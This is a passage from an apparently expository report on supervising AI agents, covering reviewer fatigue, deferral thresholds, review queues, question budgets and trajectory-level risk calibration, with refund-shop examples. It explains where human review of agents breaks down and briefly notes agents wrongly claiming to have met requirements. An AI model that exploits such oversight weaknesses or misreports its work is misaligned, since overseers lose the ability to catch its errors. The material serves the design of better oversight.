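People can avoid repeated prompts by setting rules in advance, but they may set poor ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the day's goals, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, the 113 participants either approved actions one by one, left the decisions to a model, or wrote their own rules. Those who wrote rules blocked the fewest excessive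 actions. Their rules were mostly "ask me", and most of the excessive actions went ahead because a person approved them when asked.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human oversight gets worse the more people rely on agents. Their argument has three steps:

1. Someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces more material than they can read, so they fall back on quick judgements.
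2. The agent does the work that would otherwise keep the person's skills sharp. Mitchell and colleagues take this point from Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "ironies of automation". Operators who rarely have to intervene are least prepared when something unusual happens.
3. Developers may train agents on users' approvals. If a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it, training can reward confident summaries, which makes later mistakes harder to spot.

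Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction, for instance by having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. They also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

The studies of approvals support the first step well. Evidence for the second is mixed. Skill matters, since self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If using agents eroded that skill, catch rates would fall, but participants who used agents more were no worse at fixing the defects. A study of 36 people could easily miss a gradual decline. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on research into other uses of AI, such as writing essays. They present the third step as a possible feedback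 loop but don't measure it.

They also consider the objection that better tools and clearer explanations would solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but reply that explanations depend on the same limited attention, can be wrong, and can make people trust the agent too much. The third browser study supports this reply. With the specification, people found errors faster (in 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 without it) but caught no more of them. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the specification (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

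Part of the reason may be that the specification followed the agent's account. The researchers wrote its entries by hand, but a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A display that checked each requirement against an independent record, such as the contents of the basket, might do better.

Feedback looks more promising. After their first three tasks, participants in the study of silent defects saw which of their solutions were wrong. They fixed 28% of the defects in that round and 51% in the next. They didn't check the code more often, but more of their checks addressed the task's requirements, and they were better at recognising a defect when a test exposed it. Some of the gain may have come from practice, or from realising that the tasks contained traps. Still, it suggests that a reviewer's catch rate can improve within an hour or so, rather than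 only decline.

One remedy Mitchell and colleagues suggest is planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, which would provide such feedback continually. A shop could add a few wrong refunds to the approval requests, block the payment if someone approves one, and then tell the reviewer the result. The shop could also measure the share of these errors that reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge staff.

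### Reviewers see only the cases that the rule sends them

Reviewers may miss the same errors as the agent, so a catch rate measured on all refunds can overestimate the share of errors they catch in the refunds the agent defers.

Suppose 60 of every 1,000 proposed refunds are wrong. Thirty contain a plain mistake, such as the wrong amount, and staff catch 90% of those. The other thirty depend on ambiguous evidence, like the claims about parcels left on the doorstep, and staff catch only 20%. If staff reviewed everything, their catch rate would be 55%. The agent, however, is confident about most of its plain mistakes and unsure about the ambiguous claims, so its rule defers 5 wrong refunds of the first kind and 25 of the second:

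| | Plain mistakes | Ambiguous claims | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong refunds | 30 | 30 | 55% |
| Wrong refunds that the agent defers | 5 | 25 | 32% |

If staff also refuse 5% of correct refunds, the gap between their refusal rates for wrong and correct refunds is 50 percentage points across all refunds but only about 27 across the deferred ones, which is slightly too small to justify a review. The agent also lets 25 obvious mistakes through without review, most of which staff would have caught. The gap for deferred refunds may be even smaller in practice, because the correct refunds that the agent defers also tend to look suspicious, and staff may refuse more than 5% of them.

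None of these studies measured how well reviewers judge cases selected by a deferral rule. The nearest evidence is the variation in catch rate between cases. In the study of silent defects, participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another, although the researchers had not intended the tasks to differ so much in difficulty. An average of 39% would therefore be a poor guide to how a reviewer would do if given only the hardest kind.

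In Anthropic's trial, testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode's classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). A person who reviewed only the allowed commands would therefore have caught about one dangerous command in twenty, though six cases are too few for a precise estimate.

The classifier could instead refer the commands it flags to a person. If it had done so in the trial, and the testers had behaved as before, they would have stopped 137 of the 1,053 commands. They stopped 143 with no classifier, and the classifier stopped 937 by blocking them itself. Referring a suspicious action to a weak reviewer can therefore undo most of the benefit of detecting it.

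The testers might have behaved differently if they had seen a prompt only when the classifier flagged an action. Such prompts would be rarer and more often justified, and many of the practitioners in the survey said they look harder at unexpected requests. A selective rule could therefore make reviewers more attentive while giving them harder cases. A rule that accounts for the reviewer's strengths, as in learning to defer, would also send them fewer cases that they can't judge any better than the agent.

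A shop could find out which of these effects is stronger by planting errors among its deferred refunds. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the rule defers, because obviously wrong refunds would make reviewers look better than they are. If the shop changes its threshold, the mix of deferred refunds changes too, so the shop has to measure the catch rate again.

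## Limited reviewers: budgets, queues and fatigue

The refund calculations assume that the shop can buy any number of reviews at 5 each. But two people on a refund desk can review only a limited number of refunds a day. Once their day is full, a refund that the agent defers displaces another one, makes others wait, or goes to someone who is already tired.

### A fixed number of reviews

Suppose staff have time for 60 reviews a day, and the agent can only execute a refund or defer it. What matters is the person's advantage on a case, meaning the expected loss that handing it over would avoid:

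$$\Delta(x) = \rho(x) - \mathbb{E}[\ell(m,y) \mid x].$$

The first term is the agent's expected loss and the second is the person's. As in the bounded-abstention model, swapping a deferred case for a kept one with a larger advantage lowers the expected loss and takes no extra staff time, so the agent should defer the 60 cases with the largest advantages. The best rule is therefore still to defer when $\Delta(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, but here the budget sets $\lambda$, whereas in learning to defer the review fee sets it.

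Suppose there are a hundred claims about doorstep parcels and a hundred from the route where the courier lost a van. Staff beat the agent by 1 percentage point on the doorstep claims, which avoids a loss of 2 per review, and by 8 points on the lost-van claims, which avoids 16. Sixty reviews therefore avoid a loss of 960 if spent on lost-van claims but only 120 if spent on doorstep claims, even though the agent is much less sure of the doorstep claims. The threshold $\lambda$ is 16 because a sixty-first review would go to another lost-van claim, so $\lambda$ also measures the value of extra staff time. After a hundred reviews, only doorstep claims remain. Reviewing one would avoid a loss of 2 at a cost of 5, so staff should stop there even if they have time left.

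If the reviewer catches the same share of errors on every refund, the advantage of an approval request is $qsL - (1-q)fB$, which rises with $q$. The agent can then send the 60 riskiest refunds for approval without modeling the reviewer's strengths.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, credit Raghu and colleagues (2019) with modeling an expert's error as depending on the effort spent on a case, and with asking how to divide that effort among cases. Lykouris and Weng also describe work from 2020 and 2021 in which an algorithm picks a limited number of cases for people to decide and trains a model on the rest.

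A shop with several reviewers needs a workload limit for each. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes a method by Alves and colleagues (2024) that assigns cases to several experts under such limits, using estimates of each expert's errors from past data. Picking the best person for each case in turn can go wrong under these limits. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one more claim. Ana would avoid a loss of 30 on the first claim and 28 on the second, and Ben would avoid 25 on the first but only 5 on the second. Giving the first claim to Ana leaves the second to Ben, for a total of 35. Giving the first to Ben and the second to Ana avoids 53. A separate deduction for each person's time fixes this. If the agent subtracts 10 for Ana's time and nothing for Ben's, the first claim is worth 20 with Ana and 25 with Ben, and the second is worth 18 with Ana and 5 with Ben, so the first goes to Ben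 and the second to Ana.

A daily budget doesn't account for when refund claims come in. They arrive one at a time, so the agent has to choose $\lambda$ from earlier days' claims. It will send staff more claims than they can handle on a busy morning and leave them idle on a quiet one.

### When requests queue

Suppose one reviewer handles 20 requests an hour on average, and the agent sends $n$ an hour at random times. If review times are exponentially distributed, queueing theory gives a mean time from request to verdict of $1/(20-n)$ hours when $n$ is below 20. That is 6 minutes at 10 requests an hour and 30 minutes at 18. If each hour of delay costs the shop 10 per refund, this increase in requests raises $d$ from 1 to 5.

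Each additional request also delays the others. For each hour the desk is open, requests spend a total of $n/(20-n)$ hours in the queue or under review. The derivative of that total, $20/(20-n)^2$, is the time that one more request adds across all requests, including its own.

| Requests an hour | Mean time to a verdict | Cost of the request's own delay | Waiting added for everyone | Cost of that waiting |
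|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 1 | 0.2 hours | 2 |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 2 | 0.8 hours | 8 |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 5 | 5 hours | 50 |
| 19 | 1 hour | 10 | 20 hours | 200 |

At 18 an hour, the new request waits half an hour itself and adds four and a half hours to the waits of others.

An agent will defer too much if it counts the delay to the request it defers but not the delay this adds for other requests. Suppose it proposes 100 refunds an hour with the mix used earlier: 5 have a 60% chance of being wrong, 10 have a 20% chance, 15 have a 4% chance, and the rest have less. The reviewer never errs. Reviewing any of the first 15 avoids a loss of at least 40, so the agent should defer them all. Reviewing a 4% refund avoids a loss of 8. When the reviewer gets 15 requests an hour, the refund's own delay costs 2 and the reviewer's time costs 4, so deferring seems worthwhile. The agent keeps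 deferring 4% refunds until the reviewer gets 17.5 requests an hour, when the two costs add up to 8. The extra 2.5 requests an hour avoid a loss of 20, but they use 10 of the reviewer's time and raise the total cost of waiting from 30 to 70, which leaves the shop 30 an hour worse off. If the agent had counted the delay to other requests, it would have put the cost of reviewing the first 4% refund at 12, more than the loss of 8 avoided, and executed the refund without review.

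If the agent can also refuse a refund, even a perfect reviewer is worth consulting only when the review costs less than about 18. At 18 requests an hour, one more request costs 54, so the agent should execute refunds with an error probability below 9.1% and refuse the others until the queue shortens.

### Rules that depend on the queue

The load is hard to forecast, but software can count the waiting requests. Lykouris and Weng base a rule for social media posts on that count. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or about 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. The numbers of incoming posts and available reviewers both vary over time.

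When a post arrives, the system decides at once whether to keep or remove it, and that decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it. The system also decides whether to put the post in the review queue, and which waiting post a free reviewer sees next. Let $z$ be the harm a post does in each period it stays up, which is negative if the platform is better off with it. Without a review, the best the system can do is keep or remove the post, whichever has the lower expected loss per period:

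$$r = \min\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-z,0)]\big).$$

Over a lifetime of $\ell$ periods, the loss from never reviewing the post is $r\ell$.

Platforms often send reviewers the posts whose average harm is closest to zero. Suppose posts of one type have a harm of 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, so $r$ is 0.05. Posts of another type have a harm of −4 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2. Their average harm is −2, so the system keeps them and ranks them lower for review, but $r$ is 1.2. Reviewing a post of the second type avoids 24 times as much loss on average.

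Lykouris and Weng's rule, BACID, sends a post to the queue if $\beta r\ell$ is greater than the number of posts of the same type waiting, where $\beta$ is a weight. If $r\ell$ is 50 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the system admits the post only while fewer than five posts of its type are waiting. A free reviewer gets a post from the type with the most waiting, adjusted for how long each type takes to review. Keeping a count for every type becomes impractical when there are many types, so a later version groups types with similar review times.

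The proofs compare each policy with an idealised system that has the same staff but no waiting. Using only the model, or only people, can leave an average extra loss that grows in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post. BACID's extra loss grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so a lifetime 100 times as long raises the bound tenfold. No deterministic rule can guarantee slower growth. These results assume that reviewers always discover a post's true harm and that the platform can reverse its provisional decision. A refund agent may be unable to reverse a payment, so it would normally hold the money until review, and the customer would have to wait.

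*To Defer or Not to Defer?* derives a threshold for language-model answers that changes with the length of the queue. The model answers each question 20 times, and the software records how many of the answers agree. Let $h$ be the chance that the answer is right at that level of agreement, and let $L$ be the loss from releasing a wrong one. Let $M(b)$ be the full cost of joining a queue of $b$ questions: the review fee plus the expected extra waiting, including waiting by questions that arrive later. The optimal rule is

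$$\text{defer if}\quad h < 1 - \frac{M(b)}{L}.$$

In the experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The expert finishes a review in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight questions. In the final round, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Questions already waiting | Defer if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
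| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 8 | the queue is full, so never |

When the queue is full, the system releases the model's answer no matter how likely it is to be wrong. For an agent that handles refunds, the equivalent would be paying every doubtful claim at the busiest time of day. Refusing or holding the payment would be safer.

The system doesn't know $h$ at the start, and it learns whether an answer was right only if it defers the question and the expert gets to it. The algorithm, KL-PBD, therefore uses the lowest accuracy plausible given the reviews so far, which makes it defer more at levels of agreement it has rarely tested. Its regret is its extra loss compared with a policy that knew every $h$ from the start. With $K$ levels and $T$ questions, worst-case regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{KT}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better. For 21 levels and 100,000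 questions, $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 1,450, or roughly 0.014 per question before constants and logarithms.

The experiments used small Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy on the medical questions, where the 4-billion-parameter model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its answers agreed. A rule that treated the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning algorithm on those questions, though it was competitive with KL-PBD on mathematics. Accounting for the queue gave no benefit when the expert finished every review before the next question arrived, but it mattered a great deal when the expert was slower. The paper's model of review assumes that experts never err and that every question takes equally long. Staff probably need longer for the doubtful refunds that an agent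 defers, so the real queue would grow faster than this assumption implies.

### Reviewers who tire

In these models, a long queue delays a verdict but doesn't make it worse. Real reviewers' verdicts can get worse as a session goes on, as the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's trial suggests. Each request then worsens the review of later ones, even if nobody waits.

Suppose a wrong refund loses 200 and a review costs 5. The reviewer never refuses a correct refund, and catches 90% of the wrong ones among the first 40 reviewed each day but only 50% after that. In the morning, 40 refunds arrive, each with a 4% chance of being wrong, and in the afternoon another 40 arrive, each with a 20% chance. Reviewing a morning refund avoids an expected loss of 7.2, so a rule that considers each refund alone defers all 40, for a total gain of 88. But the reviewer is then tired by the afternoon, and each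 afternoon review avoids an expected loss of 20 instead of 36. Over 40 refunds, that difference adds up to 640, so the agent should have executed the morning refunds without review.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a deferral rule, FALCON, to make this kind of trade-off. They simulate a person whose accuracy depends on $u$, the number of cases reviewed so far in the session:

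$$w(u) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\,(u/u_{\text{peak}})^2 & \text{up to } u_{\text{peak}}, \\[4pt] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1+\exp[\kappa(u-u_{\text{mid}})]} & \text{after that.} \end{cases}$$

The person's accuracy rises from $w_0$ to a peak, then declines towards $w_{\text{base}}$ at a steepness set by $\kappa$. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the first 5 cases, falls to 85% at around the 38th and is close to 70% by the 80th.

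FALCON treats the session as a constrained Markov decision process, a model of a series of choices in which each choice affects the next situation and some total must stay within limits. The situation is the current case plus the number of cases the person has already reviewed. Deferring adds one to that number, and each right answer earns a reward of 1. The person's share of the cases must stay between two limits. During training, the algorithm penalises any policy that breaks a limit and raises the penalty until the policy stays within both. FALCON sets the limits at 55% and 65% to get a coverage of about 40%.

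They tested FALCON on photographs from 100 classes, and the classifier alone labelled 65% of the photographs correctly. The scores below are accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, on a scale of 0 to 100. They compare FALCON with the best of four methods that assume the expert's performance stays constant.

| Simulated expert | Best other method, trained on this pattern | FALCON, trained on this pattern | Best other method, trained on a range of patterns | FALCON, trained on a range of patterns |
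|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely tires | 78.8 | 79.6 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Tires normally | 73.1 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 76.2 |
| Tires fast | 67.4 | 72.4 | 67.5 | 71.7 |

When each method was trained on the fatigue pattern used to test it, FALCON's lead grew from 0.8 points with an expert who barely tired to 5 points with one who tired quickly. FALCON also led when the simulated expert followed a decline measured in people reading mammograms, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

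In every test, the expert was simulated and erred at random, regardless of the image. Real people make more mistakes on the hard cases that a rule tends to defer. The simulated expert also tired equally with each case and did not recover during the session. When the expert is exhausted, FALCON gives the remaining cases to the classifier. An agent that did the same with refunds would execute them without review. A shop could instead hold doubtful refunds until a colleague starts work, or refuse them.

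A fatigue curve also fixes in advance how accuracy depends on workload. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) instead use a neural network that learns the pattern from the expert's recent record. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly clear) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Performance can also recover, for instance after lunch, so a count of cases alone may give a misleading estimate of accuracy.

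Their network receives each case along with whether the expert was right on the most recent deferred case with a known outcome. They tested it on photographs from ten classes, using simulated experts based on three real annotators whose accuracy had drifted. Compared with a standard rule that ignores time, the network raised the accuracy of the combined system from 90.4% to 93.7% for the first annotator, from 91.5% to 93.7% for the second, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, though the gain for the third annotator was too small to distinguish from chance.

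Most of the gain came from knowing the position in the sequence. A simpler version, with a separate deferral score for each position and no record of the expert's answers, did about equally well. Withholding the record from the network lowered the result by at most 0.36 points. The record helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, adding 0.58 points when one annotator's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points. A business whose staff tire at about the same time each day could therefore get most of the benefit from a threshold that varies with the time of day, without tracking each employee's answers.

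If the agent stops deferring to a reviewer because the record shows they have been doing badly, it gets no new evidence about them and can't notice when they recover. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. The record raises the same surveillance worry as planted errors, so they recommend using it only for the deferral decision.

### Questions as the scarce resource

Clarifying questions take up people's time too. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) studied interruption budgets, which cap the number of questions an agent may ask in one task. The budget covers only questions the agent chooses to ask, not confirmations that the shop's policy requires.

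They measure the burden with a user-attention cost. Each question adds 1, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking, for instance because the user had already given the answer. A language model scores both. To check this measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the higher-scoring conversation more tiring 75% of the time.

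Eight models then handled customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked:

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Share of the task reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column makes the budgets look better than they are, because an agent that asks nothing already earns most of the reward. Unlimited questions raised the average reward from roughly 35 to 49 out of 100, and a budget of one question gave up half of that gain. Still, the later questions were worth less. Those beyond the third earned 1.8 points per unit of attention, compared with an average of 3.5 for all questions. Like a daily review budget, a cap of three questions therefore puts an implicit value on attention, and a user who would give up more than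 about 2 points to save one unit is better off with the cap.

Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16%, so a cap in the software was more reliable. Choosing better questions also helped. In one version, the agent checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier replies and dropped or reworded the poor ones. This reduced the demand on attention by another 13% and lowered the reward by less than a point. Without the record, the check lowered the reward at the same level of demand, because it removed good questions about as often as bad ones.

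The right cap on questions depends on the model. On telecom support tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points over asking nothing, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. At the penalty per question that Zhang and colleagues used as an illustration, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. A cap per task also prevents an agent from using questions saved on easy tasks for hard ones. The results also depend on how much information users volunteer. With one question allowed, checking questions against the record raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points when users revealed only what it asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmarks' original instructions.

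The cap applies to each task separately, but one person may supervise several agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models this case. An agent can search records, ask the person, or continue work that doesn't depend on the missing detail. The person is available with probability $a$ in each period and answers at most one question at a time. Each unfinished task adds a penalty equal to its weight $w$ per period.

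The price of sharing the person is the expected cost of two tasks with one person between them, minus their cost if each had a person of its own. When both tasks have nothing left to do but wait, this is

$$\frac{\min(w_1, w_2)}{a},$$

because the person should answer the more urgent question first, and the other task then waits an extra $1/a$ periods on average. With weights of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time, the price is 2. It is the two-task counterpart of the waiting that one more refund request adds to the queue.

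An agent's own uncertainty and urgency don't settle who should go first. Take three tasks and a person who is always available:

| Task | Weight | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B, the person should answer A first, for an expected cost of 6.10 compared with 6.14. With C added, the person should answer B first, for an expected cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65, because A's search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. Any score computed from one task at a time ranks A and B the same way in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them.

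The proposed policy adds the prices for every pair of tasks to the cost of each task on its own, and picks the step with the lowest total. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the best possible. Ignoring the prices raised that average to 1.24%, with a worst case of 21%. A policy of always asking and never searching cost 31% more than the best possible. The advantage of pricing the person's attention grew with the number of tasks, from 2.3% with four to 12.1% with 48.

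The policy does more than reduce the number of questions. An agent that still has other work to do may be right to ask sooner than one that has finished, because the answer can arrive while it works. Asking early can also be worthwhile if the agent can search while it waits and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. Judging the agent by how often it interrupts would treat both kinds of early question as faults.

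In a test with language-model agents choosing suppliers, when the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the policy saved 11.2% compared with one that ignored the prices. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies cost the same. In the model, every answer is correct and no agent acts on a guess, but a refund agent that can guess has a cheaper alternative to waiting.

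## Risk and coverage over a sequence of actions

Exchanging a coat might take an agent twenty actions, such as looking up the customer, checking the policy, cancelling one order and reserving another coat. Selective risk and coverage measure each action separately, but the customer and the shop care about the exchange as a whole.

Suppose the agent executes all twenty actions, and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all are right is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, so 18% of exchanges contain an error. To bring that down to 5%, the shop needs an error rate of about 0.26% per action. Even if staff found no errors, they would have to check almost 1,170 executed actions to be 95% confident of a rate that low, compared with 299 for a rate of 1%.

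Coverage also shrinks as a sequence gets longer. If the agent handles 95% of actions alone and deferrals are independent, only 36% of 20-action exchanges finish without a deferral. To raise that to 90%, the agent would have to handle about 99.5% of actions alone.

Real errors and deferrals are rarely independent. If 1% of actions are wrong, the share of twenty-action exchanges with an error could be as low as 1%, if the errors all fall in the same few exchanges, or as high as 20%, if no exchange has more than one. If the agent defers 5% of actions, the share of exchanges that finish without a deferral could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. The 20% figure is the sum of the twenty risks, called the union bound, which is an upper limit however the errors are related. A shop that keeps each action's risk below 0.25% can be sure that at most 5% of exchanges contain an error, but it has to count the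 exchanges with errors to find the actual share.

### Three measures of coverage

Before counting the exchanges the agent handles alone, the shop has to decide what qualifies as one. Suppose the twenty actions are 17 look-ups that could lose 1 each, a reservation that could lose 13, a cancellation that could lose 70 and a refund that could lose 200, for a total potential loss of 300.

| Actions the agent defers | Finishes without a deferral | Share of actions unattended | Share of potential loss unattended |
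|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 100% | 100% |
| One look-up | no | 95% | 99.7% |
| The refund | no | 95% | 33% |
| The reservation, cancellation and refund | no | 85% | 6% |

Customers care most about whether an exchange finishes without a deferral, because a deferral makes them wait. Both of the main sources on trajectory guarantees use a version of this measure. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) either accepts a whole run or intervenes in it. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) defines a trajectory escalation rate, the chance that at least one stage of a task goes to a person.

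The share of actions unattended is ordinary coverage, which Feng and colleagues reported for their phone agent. It tracks reviewers' workload but counts a deferred look-up the same as a deferred refund. We define the share of potential loss unattended by weighting each action by its stakes $L$. This measures how much damage the agent could do before anyone looks, but it doesn't account for how likely the damage is.

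### Three measures of risk

Risk has the same ambiguity. Here are three ways the exchange could go badly:

| What happens | Any harmful action | Total loss | Task failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reserves the wrong size, notices and corrects it | yes | 2 | no |
| The agent sends the refund to the wrong card | yes | 200 | yes |
| The agent gives up before changing anything | no | 20 | yes |

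Li counts a trajectory as failed if any stage fails, and Opoku and Banahene's default label does much the same. This rule suits a shop that can't tolerate any harm, but it counts a brief mistake with a reservation as heavily as a lost refund. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, try to predict task failure, which ignores damage the agent does on the way to a successful result.

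Total loss, which we define here as the sum of the losses from every action, is closest to what the shop pays. The expected total is the sum of the actions' expected losses, whether or not their errors cluster, so if each of twenty actions has an expected loss of 0.5, the exchange has an expected loss of 10. This only works if the loss from one action doesn't depend on the others. Conformal risk control also needs a maximum loss, so the shop would have to cap what the agent can spend in one task.

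### Actions that are harmful only together

Suppose someone asks the shop to change the email address on an account, and then asks for a password reset link. Each request is routine on its own, since customers do change their email addresses and a reset link normally goes to the account's owner. But granting both in this order gives control of the account to whoever wrote the messages.

An auditor who judged the actions one at a time would probably mark both as right. The exchange would then count as having no harmful action and no loss, and the task would count as a success because the agent did what the messages asked. None of the three measures of risk would include the harm unless someone judged the exchange as a whole, for instance by including what the thief went on to buy.

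*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of labelling a step. Under the usual convention, a step is right if it achieves its local goal. Under a survival convention, it is right if the task can still succeed afterwards. The survival convention would mark the reset link as wrong but the address change as right, since the agent could still have checked the customer's identity. An auditor can apply this convention only by considering everything that might follow, which nobody can observe while the agent is working. Estimating the survival label is therefore as hard as estimating whether the whole task will succeed.

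A deferral rule that scores each action without the history has the same problem. Its estimate of $q$ could be close to zero for both actions, so it would defer neither.

### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated trajectory

Lin and colleagues distinguish calibrated confidence in single steps from a calibrated forecast of success on the whole task. The forecast probabilities have to match the actual success rate separately at each point in the task. Otherwise, a forecast that was too low early and too high later could appear calibrated because the errors cancelled out.

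Multiplying calibrated step confidences doesn't guarantee a calibrated confidence for the whole trajectory. For example, an agent might take two actions that both rely on one customer record, which is correct half the time. Each action is right half the time, so 50% confidence in each is calibrated. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both are right, but the true chance is 50%, because they are right or wrong together. If one action were right exactly when the other was wrong, the true chance would be zero, even though 50% confidence in each would still be calibrated.

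For two steps that are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and whose outcomes have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both are right is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With more steps, the exact answer is the product of conditional probabilities. Let $p_k$ be the overall chance that step $k$ is right, $e_k$ the chance that every earlier step was right, and $t_k$ the chance that step $k$ is right when every earlier step was. Lin and colleagues' result can be written as

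$$t_k = p_k + \rho_k\sqrt{\frac{(1-e_k)\,p_k(1-p_k)}{e_k}},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between step $k$ being right and all the earlier steps being right. Suppose a step is right 99% of the time overall, the earlier steps were all right with probability 82%, and the correlation is only 0.1. Then $t_k$ is about 99.5%, so on a clean run the chance of an error at this step is roughly half of the 1% average.

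Positive correlation between errors therefore makes the simple product of per-step confidences too pessimistic, which is the safer direction, while overconfidence makes it too optimistic. If an agent reports 95% confidence in each of twenty steps but is right only 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the product gives a 36% chance of getting every step right when the true chance is 12%. Lin and colleagues tested chains of four unrelated questions and found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product over a chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence shifted the estimate by 0.468 and correlation by only 0.048.

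Correlation mattered more when steps depended on each other. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on 512 attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps each. They counted a step as right if it didn't lengthen the remaining route to the goal, according to the simulator's planner. By step 20, the product of average step accuracies was 49%, but 62% of runs had no errors. By step 50, the figures were 14% and 27%.

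The agents also forecast at every step whether the whole task would succeed. The figures below are the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require searching several documents.

| Model | Task | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 |
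| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models grew more overconfident as the run went on, although the late figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from only 13 forecasts and the other models are small or old. The overconfidence probably grew because successful runs finish early, so the runs that last are mostly failing, and the agents didn't lower their forecasts enough to match. Rescaling Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts with the same correction at every step cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

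The step number might be a better predictor of success than the agent's own forecast. On ALFWorld, a simple model that used only the step number predicted success with an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B, while the agent's forecast scored 0.533. For Llama-3.1-8B, the forecast scored 0.293, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. On HotpotQA, where most runs took about three steps, the forecasts ranked runs slightly better than the step number did.

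The first mistake in an ALFWorld run typically came early, about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama-3.1-8B. Both agents had rated their confidence in that action at about 85% on average. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later returned to where it had been before the mistake, but at most 10% of them went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used undoing the mistake.

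### Calibrating on the whole run

If confidence scores for single steps can't be combined reliably, a calibrator can learn from complete runs. Zhang and colleagues compute 48 summary statistics from the probabilities a model gives to its tokens, such as how they fluctuate within a step and how they change between steps. A logistic regression uses these statistics to estimate the probability that the run succeeded.

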